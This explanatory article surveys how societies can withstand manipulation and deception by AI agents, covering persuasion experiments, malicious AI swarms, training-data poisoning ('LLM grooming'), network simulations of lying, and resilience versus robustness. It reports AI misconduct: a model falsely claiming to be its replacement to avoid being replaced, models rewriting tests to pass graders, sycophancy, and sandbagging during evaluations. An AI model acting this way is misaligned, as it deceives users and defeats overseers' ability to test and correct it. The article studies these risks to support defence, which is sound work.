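# Societal resilience to manipulation and deception by AI agents

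## What deceptive AI agents are and how they harm a society

Societal resilience to manipulation and deception by AI agents is a society's ability to keep working while some of its members, human or artificial, mislead the others, and to recover when they succeed. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps through actions such as sending messages, using software or making payments. A group, firm or country in which people and AI agents act on what the others tell them is a mixed human-AI system, sometimes called a "hybrid society". Researchers in AI safety, psychology, network science and ecology study this resilience, and they assume that some attempts to mislead will get past any filter.

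Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief that serves the deceiver's goal. This can be done by lying, by selecting which true facts to present, or by creating a false appearance, such as a crowd of invented supporters. Manipulation means steering someone's choice by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, with or without false statements.

Neither deception nor manipulation is new. *Effects of Deception in Social Networks* (Iñiguez, Govezensky et al., 2014) cites a survey in which 1,000 Americans reported an average of 1.65 lies a day, with 5% of respondents telling half of them. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives two reasons why societies can tolerate the milder forms, such as an advertiser's selective praise. The first is that people expect them and understand one another's minds well enough to adjust. The second is that people are similar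 enough in ability that nobody gains very much from statements that are slanted but strictly true. Both reasons weaken when the speaker is an AI system that can write to millions of people individually and whose workings nobody understands intuitively.

### Defining deception without reading minds

On the traditional philosophical account, deceivers intend to make someone believe something they themselves think is false. This account is hard to apply to AI systems because philosophers dispute whether these systems have beliefs and intentions, and there is no agreed way to identify the ones they may have. Tarsney therefore defines deception by its effect on the listener. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to the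 question and has had adequate time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse under the same conditions.

Suppose a voter thinks a new tax is 40% likely to raise rents, but would say 60% after studying the evidence for a week. A message that lowers her estimate to 30% deceives her, even if every sentence in it is true. So does one that raises it to 90%, because it moves her from 20 points below her considered view to 30 points above it.

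Tarsney compares a person's beliefs with what that person would conclude after a proper inquiry, rather than with the truth, so that well-meant deceit still counts as deception. If the standard were the belief best supported by the evidence, an AI system could hide data on a vaccine's side effects to lead people to the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe, and this would count as honest. His definition is hard to apply at scale, because an evaluator would have to compare what people believed before hearing from the AI system, what they believed afterwards, and what they concluded after a proper inquiry. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model.

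*AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), takes a narrower definition from the biology of animal signals. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief in response and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and the belief does not match the sender's own. The receiver may be a person, an automated grader or another AI agent. The definition does not require intention, but its last condition still refers to a mental state, the sender's belief. The survey's separate test for distinguishing deception from error avoids that difficulty by using three observable marks: the signal becomes more likely as its payoff to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does in ways that a controlled experiment can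 measure.

The two definitions classify a chatbot's invented scholarly reference differently. Under Tarsney's, the reference is deceptive because it leads the reader to believe in a paper that does not exist. Under Chen and colleagues', it is a hallucination, a failure of ability, unless the chatbot reliably invents references in situations where doing so earns it trust. Chen and colleagues' definition is useful to a developer deciding how to retrain the system, because a system that uses falsehood as a strategy will adapt to the countermeasure, unlike one that is making mistakes. Tarsney's is useful to someone deciding whether to act on the chatbot's answer, who only needs to know that it may mislead her.

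### Where deceptive agents come from

In the most familiar case, an AI agent deceives because a person wants it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reproduces an email that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for a phishing study. The email invites an expert to join a research project on AI-enabled cyber threats, and the model based it on a profile of the expert that was also written by an AI system. If a scammer sends such an email, the law can treat the AI system as an instrument, as if the scammer had typed the words. Responsibility is harder to assign when a political campaign has a language model write personal text messages to voters and some contain falsehoods that nobody on the staff knows about.

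Other agents deceive because their training rewarded deception. Developers shape an AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, but a score can reflect only what the rater or grading program detects. A model rewarded for users' approval can learn to agree with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Chen and colleagues mention certain versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. A model rewarded for code that passes its tests can learn to deceive the grading program by rewriting the tests. Efforts to prevent deception can backfire, because penalising the deception that a monitor catches favours deception that the monitor misses.

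In practice, human instruction and learned behaviour mix. Bengio and colleagues reprint an exchange in which researchers gave Claude 3 Opus a goal, told it to defend that goal at all costs, and then showed it messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. When the supposed managers asked where the new model had gone, Claude claimed to be the new model, although nobody had told it to lie.

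An honest agent can do the same damage if somebody has deceived it first. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, describes "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with fabricated text so that large language models (LLMs) absorb it in training. Its example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains. The pages are awkward to use and few humans visit them, which suggests that the network is meant for the web crawlers that gather training data. Attackers can also plant instructions in material that an agent will read while it works, or corrupt a database it relies on. Such an agent deceives no one by the signalling definition, since it passes on what it has taken in, but by Tarsney's definition its statements are as deceptive as the original forgery. Inspecting the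 agent for hidden aims will not reveal the fault, which is in its sources.

### How persuasive AI systems are

The best evidence on AI systems' ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the basic design, British participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something neutral.

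The AI systems were compared with skilled human persuaders. One group came from the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Among participants who began opposed to the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group. Then 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.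 They improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

| Human persuaders | Lead of the AI systems over them (percentage points of attitude change) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

Limiting an AI system to human length and speed did eliminate its lead over the coached debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limit, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation also dropped from about 37 to about 12. Across the thirteen conditions in the first two experiments, this number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Thirteen data points are few, and the limit changed other things too, including how well people felt understood.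 Still, the experiment makes it likely that the advantage comes mostly from volume, which a platform or an institution can restrict.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI system or to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

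The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade people with information, so none of this was a test of deceit. But the proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. An agent arguing for something false would therefore have been at little disadvantage.

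The effect also fades. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A follow-up on donations after about four and a half months found no remaining effect from either. The participants were paid volunteers who had a long conversation with a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that those conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

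The evidence on agents that set out to mislead is more limited. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, a research hackathon project, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed AI assistants to steer users towards decisions that contradicted the users' stated goals. The eight scenarios ranged from choosing lunch to reporting misconduct at work. Assistants that could not plan beforehand succeeded in 2% of cases after one recommendation and in 6% when they could adjust it after a reply. Assistants that planned first succeeded in 15% and 36% of cases, respectively. They were less blunt, first agreeing with the user, then emphasising the risks of what the user wanted, and then suggesting an alternative.

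The users in that experiment were themselves language models playing characters, so the percentages can't be taken as estimates of human gullibility. They may be more relevant to mixed human-AI systems, where the party taking the advice is often another model, though a model playing a pet owner with a career problem still differs somewhat from an AI agent at work. Pi and colleagues also tested a detector, a language model that summarised each speaker's intentions before giving a verdict. It missed 73% of the malicious assistants when asked for a yes or no. Having it give a score from 0 to 10, with a low threshold for raising the alarm, reduced the share missed to 20% but increased false alarms from 15 to 129 among roughly 6,500 harmless conversations.

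### What has happened outside experiments

Coordinated groups of AI agents are a bigger worry than a single agent in a single conversation. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight, and can operate across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts posted near-identical messages at coordinated times, and detectors look for that pattern. A swarm whose members have their own slang, photographs and habits is much harder to detect this way. It could also test many versions of a message on live audiences and keep the ones that work.

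Much of this is projection, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms to democracy conditional on how platforms, media and politicians behave. They cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human labour, which AI agents would remove.

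Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to February 2026 and concluded that real-world use of AI to influence people is documented but not yet widespread. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their products found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Plausible reasons why these findings differ from laboratory results are that reaching people with a message often costs more than writing it, that changing one's mind has consequences outside a survey, and that people hear competing views.

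The 1% figure may be too low because it covers only what somebody recognised. In one study cited in the same report, people who had chatted for five minutes mistook GPT-4o's text for human writing 77% of the time. The count would miss an undetected swarm, but a low count is not evidence that hidden swarms exist. AI's ability to deceive people is well established, but large effects outside experiments are not. Hackenburg and colleagues, in a paper from later in the year, mention reports of campaigns and covert operations that use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, though those reports don't measure the effects. If the influence of one conversation mostly wears off within months, lasting influence depends largely on whether the conversations continue, and a swarm's persistent agents are well suited to continuing them.

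### Three levels of damage

Deception most visibly harms the person deceived, who may send money to a cloned voice or make a worse decision than she would have made alone. Her mistakes can also harm her employer. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which 108 participants worked with documents of about 40,000 words, and AI sabotage raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. Losses to individuals and employers can be severe, but a society can in principle count them, compensate the victims and correct the false beliefs one by one.

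Deceptive AI agents can also do harm by misleading people about what others believe. Citizens take cues from what their peers seem to think, often more than from evidence. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of agents to exploit this by planting the same narrative in many separate communities and liking one another's posts, until a majority from all sides seems to agree. They call the result synthetic consensus. Fact-checkers may be unable to refute the individual posts, which can consist entirely of opinions, even though together they give a false impression of how many people hold those opinions. People who never change their own views can still misjudge how many neighbours share them, and this may affect how they vote and whether they speak up.

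Faked consensus also makes a society worse at finding things out. A crowd's average judgement can beat an expert's because individual errors cancel, but they cancel only if people err independently. If the errors of *n* people have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as good as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand people is only as good as that of about ten independent people. A swarm that nudges everybody slightly in the same direction can therefore do a lot of harm to collective judgement while hardly changing any one person's view, and an inquiry that looks for deceived individuals may miss the harm.

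General trust can fall even among people whom nobody has deceived. People normally believe what they are told until something makes them suspicious, such as knowing that much online speech may be artificial. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may therefore welcome exposure, since proof of manipulation can create as much doubt as the manipulation itself. Real people then have to defend themselves against accusations of being bots. Deceivers may also become less trusting themselves. *Deception is associated with reduced social connection* (Sprigings, Brown and ten Brinke, 2023) found that people who lie tend to assume that others are lying too, and that this impedes their ability to form connections even when nobody detects the lie. The paper draws on video conversations (776 participants), an experiment with text conversations (416) and a survey (399). Whether the same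 happens to people who have an AI agent lie for them is an open question, and a pressing one if the practice becomes common.

What lying does to a whole network is hard to observe, so Iñiguez and colleagues simulated it. Their model has no AI agents in it, only abstract individuals. Each individual *i* has a private opinion *x* between −1 and +1 on some issue and a public opinion *y*, which is the average of what *i* tells its neighbours. Individuals adjust their opinions to what neighbours tell them and to the mood of the wider network. They always tell the truth to a neighbour with whom they share another neighbour, as close friends do. To anyone else, individual *j* tells *i* a blend:

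*τ* · *x*ⱼ ± (1 − *τ*) · *y*ᵢ

Here *τ* is the honesty of the society, from 0 to 1. With a plus sign, the speaker shades the message towards the listener's public opinion, which is the model's version of a white lie. With a minus sign the speaker shades it the opposite way; this stands for selfish or hostile lying. The tie between the two then strengthens or weakens at a rate proportional to

*T* = | (*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ)/2 + 3(*y*ᵢ + *y*ⱼ)/2 | − 1

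A tie that falls to zero breaks, and the individuals with the fewest ties get the first chance at new ones.

With white lies at half honesty (*τ* = ½), the network settled into two large communities joined by weak ties. At zero honesty, those communities broke into small, tight cliques that the less honest individuals still linked. Selfish lies did far more damage, leaving small groups with only weak connections at half honesty and almost everyone alone at zero. They also left more individuals unable to reach a decision, while white lies slightly reduced that number.

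It is not very surprising that flattery holds this society together, because the model assumes a formula that rewards visible agreement. If two people with firm and opposite views both speak honestly, *T* is −1, and their tie decays just as it would between liars. If one of them feigns agreement, *T* rises to 2. The model also assumes that the types of liar are fixed and that nobody learns, investigates or retaliates. It does show that lies between pairs of people can break up a network far beyond those pairs, and that the kind of lie matters as much as the amount.

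Iñiguez and colleagues did not test AI agents, but if the distinction applies to them, agents that sow hostility would do visible damage by breaking social ties, while the harm from sycophantic agents would be harder to see. A sycophantic agent tells white lies in the model's sense, because it repeats people's opinions back to them. A society full of such agents might look cohesive while its members drifted away from what they would believe on reflection, so cohesion is a poor measure of whether people are being misled.

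Removing liars from a social network may also separate the groups they connect. In the simulations, honest individuals clustered in tight groups, complete liars ended up on the margins, and moderately deceptive individuals sat on the paths between groups. *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks* (2015), a later study with a similar model, likewise found that individuals with a larger share of deceptive interactions connected communities with different opinions. If AI agents come to connect groups in this way, as translators, summarisers or go-betweens, removing a deceptive one may cut the only link between two groups.

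## How resilience differs from robustness

Robustness means keeping performance unchanged under a range of disturbances or attacks specified in advance. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) surveys how different disciplines use the word and reports that control engineers call a system robust only relative to a set of uncertainties assumed beforehand. A spam filter that catches 99% of a test collection of fraudulent emails is robust in this sense, but that figure doesn't show how the filter would handle an email unlike any in the collection.

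Resilience means absorbing a disturbance, keeping essential functions going, recovering and adapting, even when nobody foresaw the disturbance. Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish resilience from robustness in networks of communicating machines. Designers of robust systems presume they can describe the likely stresses beforehand, whereas those who design for resilience expect surprises and plan how to notice and adjust to them while the system is running.

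Bengio and colleagues group resilience measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. A society might resist AI-generated fakes by teaching people what they can look like. It might absorb the fakes that still circulate by labelling them while platforms keep running, recover by telling customers and the press what was false, and adapt by making whoever spread the fakes legally liable. The glossary of their report leaves resistance out of its definition of resilience. This narrower definition is better for comparing resilience with robustness, because robustness mostly means resisting attacks.

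The difference can decide which of two organisations is safer. Suppose two offices pay invoices. Office A blocks 99% of the kinds of deception it knows about, but needs 60 days to recover from one that succeeds. Office B blocks 90% and needs 10 days. The expected loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and by the days needed to recover from each success.

| | Office A | Office B |
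|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts of a known kind | 10 × 0.01 × 60 = 6 days | 10 × 0.10 × 10 = 10 days |
| Ten attempts of a new kind, half of them blocked | 10 × 0.50 × 60 = 300 days | 10 × 0.50 × 10 = 50 days |

An auditor who tests both offices with known deceptions will prefer Office A. If *q* is the share of attempts that are new, Office A loses 0.6(1 − *q*) + 30*q* days per attempt on average, and Office B loses (1 − *q*) + 5*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 1.6%, so Office B loses fewer days if more than roughly one attempt in 64 is new.

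The example assumes that Office B recovers from an unfamiliar deception as quickly as from a familiar one. This may be too generous, since its staff would first have to work out what had happened. But Office B still does better against unfamiliar deceptions as long as it recovers from them in less than the 60 days Office A takes.

### Speed of return and distance from the threshold

"Recovering well" can mean returning quickly from a small shock or surviving a large one, and these are different abilities. The distinction comes from ecology, where *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) contrasted two ways of judging a system. An engineer whose device performs one task under predictable conditions wants constant performance and corrects every small departure from it. Someone studying a lake or a forest, which outside events keep disturbing unexpectedly, has more reason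 to ask whether its species will persist. Insect populations, for example, can vary enormously from year to year and still persist.

Holling pictured a map on which each point stands for one combination of predator and prey numbers. If the populations start within a region he called a "domain of attraction", they move towards a steady balance, but outside it one of them eventually dies out. In one model he describes, the prey cannot reproduce below a minimum density, so they die out if a shock pushes them below it, however well the two populations regulated each other before.

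One of Holling's real cases is a small crater lake in Italy. Its productivity stayed low while the surrounding land changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then the construction of the Via Cassia, around 171 BC, slightly altered the flow of water, and the whole lake suddenly changed. In the North American Great Lakes, fishers took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for long periods before the stocks abruptly collapsed, and the stocks showed no sign of returning to their earlier levels after fishing eased. A manager who judged the fishery by its catches would have thought it healthy until shortly before the collapse. Holling thought it at least conceivable that managing a fishery for the largest steady yield makes extinction more likely.

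According to Psych Safety's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a summary of Holling's 1973 paper, Holling first called a system's quick return to normal "stability" and used "resilience" for persistence. Many other researchers used "resilience" for quick return, and Holling's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996) gave each meaning its own name. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its normal state after a small disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can take before it shifts into a different lasting state. The threshold is the point beyond which the system moves away from its former state instead of returning to it. The US Geological Survey's *Ecological resilience* (2016) gives the example of a thriving city that falls into a poverty trap, and notes that such a shift is often obvious afterward but difficult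 to predict.

A small model puts numbers on both meanings. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real society. Let *x* be the share of members who deal honestly, and suppose that it changes over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*(1 − *x*)(*x* − *a*)

The term *x*(1 − *x*) is largest when honest and dishonest members are equally common, because people then have the most opportunity to see and copy the other behavior. The term (*x* − *a*) determines whether honesty spreads or declines. If more than a share *a* of members are honest, honesty benefits people, because they mostly meet others who treat them fairly, and it spreads. If fewer are honest, it declines. The constant *k* sets how fast honesty spreads or declines. A society in which everyone is honest stays that way, as does one in which everyone is dishonest, and *a* is the threshold between these two outcomes.

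To find how quickly honesty returns, suppose a small share *e* of members has turned dishonest, so that *x* = 1 − *e*. Because *x* is close to 1, the equation reduces to d*e*/d*t* ≈ −*k*(1 − *a*)*e*. Dishonesty therefore shrinks at a rate of *k*(1 − *a*), which measures the society's engineering resilience. Its ecological resilience is 1 − *a*, the distance from full honesty to the threshold. The table compares a "quick" society with a "sturdy" one.

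| | Quick society | Sturdy society |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of change, *k* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Threshold, *a* | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rate of return after a small shock, *k*(1 − *a*) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Time to halve a small outbreak of dishonesty | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Largest fall in honesty it can survive | just under 40 points | just under 70 points |
| After a fall to *x* = 0.5 | honesty disappears | honesty recovers fully |

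The quick society recovers faster from small shocks, but only the sturdy society can recover from a shock that halves the number of honest members. The quick society recovers faster only while more than 90% of members are honest. Below that, its honest share grows more slowly than the sturdy society's would, because it is closer to its threshold. A government that tested both societies with small shocks, the only kind it could responsibly try, would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

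Watching what happens right after a large shock may not help much either. At *x* = 0.5, honesty declines at a rate of 0.025 in the quick society and grows at the same rate in the sturdy one. Both changes are slow at first, so someone with imprecise measurements could easily mistake one for the other.

The threshold is fixed in the model, but real societies can move it, for example by making honest members easier to recognise. In the model, everyone is also equally likely to meet everyone else. A society of separate communities might lose honesty in one and keep it in the rest.

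### Agents with one property and not the other

The two offices and the two societies are invented, but researchers have measured robustness and resilience separately in artificial agents. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The teams controlled simulated robotic hands, drones, traffic and power grids in 18 tasks.

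The researchers disturbed the teams in 13 ways. Six distorted what the agents observed, six changed their actions, and one altered the environment, for example by adding obstacles. Some of the distortions were random noise, while others came from an adversary that had learned which interference would do the most damage. The researchers tested 34 variants of the training method under 27 conditions, with five random starting points for each task, which produced 82,620 results.

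Each team received two scores for its policy, the rule by which agents turn observations into actions:

*J*(robustness) = average of Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜ, starting normally, with the disturbance acting throughout

*J*(resilience) = average of Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜ, starting from the state the disturbance has caused, with the disturbance switched off

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robustness score measures how well a team works during the trouble, and the resilience score measures how well it works after the trouble has left it in a bad position.

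Two cases with pairs of drones show how the scores can come apart. In one, each drone had to fly to its own target while an adversary slightly distorted what both of them observed. They reached roughly the right areas but could not hold their positions. Once the distortion stopped, they flew to their targets without difficulty, so they were resilient without being robust. In the other case, both drones had to reach the same target in a space with more and larger obstacles than usual. They managed it with minor collisions. But when the researchers removed the added obstacles and started the drones from where the disturbed flight had left them, close to the target, one of them accelerated too hard and overshot. It turned back, and then neither drone could settle. These drones were robust without being resilient. (The paper's appendix has the headings of the two cases the wrong way round.)

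Li and colleagues attribute the overshooting to a gap in the drones' training. The drones had always started far from the target, where accelerating hard is the right response. Starting close to it looked similar enough that they accelerated hard there too. An office could fail in the same way if its staff had practised spotting false invoices but not running the office after paying one.

Across all the tasks, teams that cooperated best under normal conditions also tended to be robust and resilient when disturbances were mild. With severe disturbances, this relationship weakened, and there was little correlation between robustness and resilience.

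Protection against one kind of disturbance also did not carry over well to another. Teams that coped with interference in their actions could still fail when an adversary distorted their observations, and teams that coped with a small disturbance to every agent could fail after a large disturbance to a single agent. Li and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they call the different kinds "uncorrelated". Their statistical tests show only that scores correlate significantly less between kinds than within them.

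This was true of resilience as well as robustness, and it weakens the case for Office B. Its ten-day recovery from forged invoices may not predict how long it would take to recover from a cloned-voice fraud. Recovery procedures probably transfer better than filters if they don't depend on how the deception worked. For example, restoring last week's payment records is useful whatever lie corrupted them. But an office that relies on such procedures should test them with several unrelated kinds of deception.

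The experiments do not suggest that designers must give up robustness to get resilience. On average, choosing the best training settings for each task improved normal performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The researchers selected the settings using these same scores, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated, but all three did rise together. They also found that normal performance could level off during training while robustness and resilience were still changing. A developer who tracks only normal performance therefore cannot tell which version of the system to keep.

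Giving every agent the same policy, a common training method, often lowered all three scores, though it helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents had similar jobs. Li and colleagues think a shared policy makes a team more vulnerable once something has affected some of its members. AI agents built on the same model might likewise share a weakness that lets one deception fool them all.

None of these agents was deceiving the others for its own ends. Distorted observations resemble deception because they make an agent act on a false picture of its surroundings, but controlling a drone is very different from judging whether a colleague is telling the truth. The policies also stayed fixed during the tests, so the resilience score measures recovery, not adaptation. The study is good evidence that resilience and robustness are distinct, and that one can't be inferred from the other when it matters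 most, but it doesn't show how resilient or robust a human organisation is.

### Robust yet fragile

Preparing for one attack can make another attack worse. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle developed this idea around 1999 in their theory of "highly optimized tolerance", and called the systems it applies to "robust yet fragile".

In one model, a forest manager wants to keep as many trees as possible. Firebreaks take up land where trees could grow, so the manager puts most of them where sparks usually fall and leaves large unbroken stands where sparks are rare. Most fires stay small, and the forest is very productive. But a spark that lands in one of the large stands destroys far more than it would in a forest with evenly spaced firebreaks. The manager's plan is still the best one for the expected sparks, but optimising for them makes the forest vulnerable to unexpected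 ones.

Carlson and Doyle also treated the problem more abstractly, as dividing limited resources among possible events. A simple version shows how the same thing could happen in an office. Suppose staff have 100 hours a month for checking, and 90% of attempted deceptions are forged invoices and 10% are cloned voices. Suppose also that if staff spend *r* of those hours guarding against one kind of deception, the office loses an average of 100/*r* days to each attempt of that kind.

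If the office spends 50 hours each on forged invoices and cloned voices, it loses two days per attempt. Its expected loss is lowest if it divides its hours in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which here means 75 hours for invoices and 25 for voices. It then loses 1.3 days to a forged invoice and four to a cloned voice, for an average of 1.6. This reduces the expected loss by a fifth but doubles the damage from a cloned voice. If deceivers notice this and switch entirely to cloned voices, the office loses four days per attempt instead of the two it would lose with an even split.

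Hardening can also increase exposure by changing how people behave. Staff who know that a filter catches nearly everything have less reason to question a message that gets through. Testing the filter alone would not reveal this effect.

Hardening can still be worthwhile. The optimised office does better while the mix of attacks stays the same, and some precautions cost little and help against many kinds of deception. For example, a daily limit on how much one employee can pay out reduces the loss from both forged invoices and cloned voices. The danger is greatest when an organisation has a fixed budget, spends it according to past attacks, and faces an attacker who can choose the next one.

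### Why a deceiver is not like a storm

Engineers and ecologists developed most of these ideas for disturbances such as droughts, storms and broken components, which do not adapt to defences. A deceiver can adapt, and the defence then influences which attacks come next.

At Office A, a known deception succeeds once in a hundred attempts and a new one succeeds half the time. A deceiver who cares only about cost per success should therefore switch to a new method if it costs less than 50 times as much per attempt. At Office B, switching is worthwhile only if the new method costs less than five times as much. Office A's excellent filter gives deceivers a stronger reason to try something new, which helps push the share of new attempts above the 1.6% at which Office A stops being the safer office.

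The filter still helps because deceivers who cannot devise anything new need a hundred attempts for each success at Office A but only ten at Office B, and many may give up. How much it helps depends on how hard it is to invent new deceptions. AI agents could make this easier if, as Schroeder and colleagues expect of malicious swarms, they can test many versions of a message and keep whichever works.

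A deceiver also has reason to hide the damage. A town knows the morning after a storm that it needs repairs, but an office that has paid a false supplier may not find out for months. Its recovery time should include the period before anyone notices. If a deception stays hidden for 100 days, Office A needs 160 days in total and Office B needs 110. The delay makes Office B's faster repairs much less valuable. It recovers less than one and a half times as fast as Office A, compared with six times as fast when both offices discover the problem immediately.

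Li and colleagues measured resilience with the disturbance switched off. This is reasonable for a gust of wind, but an AI agent may keep deceiving people. Subtracting a constant *c* from the right-hand side of the equation in the honesty model represents deceptive agents that turn a steady number of members dishonest. The quick society can withstand a *c* of up to about 0.032, and the sturdy society up to about 0.042. Just below its limit, the quick society settles at 82% honest members. With slightly more pressure, honesty eventually disappears. An official who knew that the threshold was 60% would think that 82% left plenty of room.

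Perhaps the hardest problem is that a deceiver can corrupt the reports others use to judge the recovery. The drones could not do this, because the simulator calculated their scores. An office that catches an AI agent lying about purchases may retrain it, test it and put it back to work. If the agent behaves well only during tests, the office will appear to have recovered when it has not. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also describe "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability in a test, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. These observations come from pre-release testing and do not show that an agent has faked an organisation's recovery, but they make it unsafe to treat an agent's test results as proof that the problem is over.

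The same problem affects systems that are meant to correct themselves. In the design by Alshammari and Bennis, each agent predicts what it will observe next and concludes that its picture of the world is wrong if its predictions miss by more than a set amount often enough. This works well if a sensor fails or conditions change, but a deceiver who controls both what an agent believes and what it later observes can keep the two consistent, so the agent detects no error. The agent's neighbours can warn it, but only if the deceiver hasn't misled them too. Judging whether a system has recovered therefore requires evidence that the deceiver cannot control, such as a bank's record of payments or a count of the goods in the warehouse.

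### Making resilience testable

Critics can reasonably object that "resilience" is too vague to test. In *Resilience*, a handbook chapter on the concept's role in sustainability science, Thorén (2021) calls it "famously messy" and thinks it has become messier with time. Proverbio and colleagues found that some biologists use "stability" for the speed of return after a disturbance, which engineers tend to call "resilience". If a definition covers resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting, almost any sensible policy can count as building resilience, and almost any outcome short of ruin as a sign of it.

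In 2001, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues published a paper with the question "Resilience of what to what?" in its title. A claim about resilience can be tested only if it specifies what should persist and which disturbance it should survive. For an organisation or a society, the claim must also specify how quickly recovery must happen and how much loss is acceptable in the meantime.

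A more specific version of the claim that Office B "is resilient to deception" might be that if deceivers mislead any one of its five managers for up to a month, the office will still pay at least 90% of genuine invoices on time, lose no more than £20,000, and correct its accounts within ten days of discovering the deception. This version specifies the function (paying genuine suppliers), the disturbance (one misled manager), the time and the acceptable losses. The office can test the claim by having someone deceive a manager in an authorised exercise, which could show that the claim is false.

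Changing one of these specifications can change which society is more resilient. If the measure is time, the quick society is more resilient to a five-point fall in honesty, but the sturdy society is more resilient to a 50-point fall. The choice of function matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues mention that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights remained delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. The airports recovered well if their function was to have usable runways, but badly if it was to get passengers to their destinations.

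A critic might object that the test turns resilience back into robustness, because it requires someone to specify the disturbance, and resilience is supposed to cover disturbances that nobody foresaw. Specifying the disturbance by its effect rather than its method reduces this problem. "One manager believes something false for a month" covers a forged email, a cloned voice and techniques that nobody has invented yet. Li and colleagues similarly scored resilience from the state in which a disturbance had left a team. A new kind of deception could still mislead all five managers at once, which the test would not have covered. An office can therefore claim resilience only to the damage it has specified, and must decide separately how likely worse damage is.

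Alshammari and Bennis make the time requirement more precise by measuring the recovery of beliefs separately from the recovery of actions. Their definition sets a maximum time for agents to regain an accurate picture of the world and a minimum time for which they must keep it. It sets the same two kinds of limit for acting well on that picture. The separation is useful for studying deception because beliefs and actions can recover at different times. Employees may learn on Monday that a supplier is fake but keep paying it until Friday because nobody has cancelled the standing order. The minimum times matter because an office that corrects its accounts but falls for the same supplier a week later has not recovered in any useful sense.

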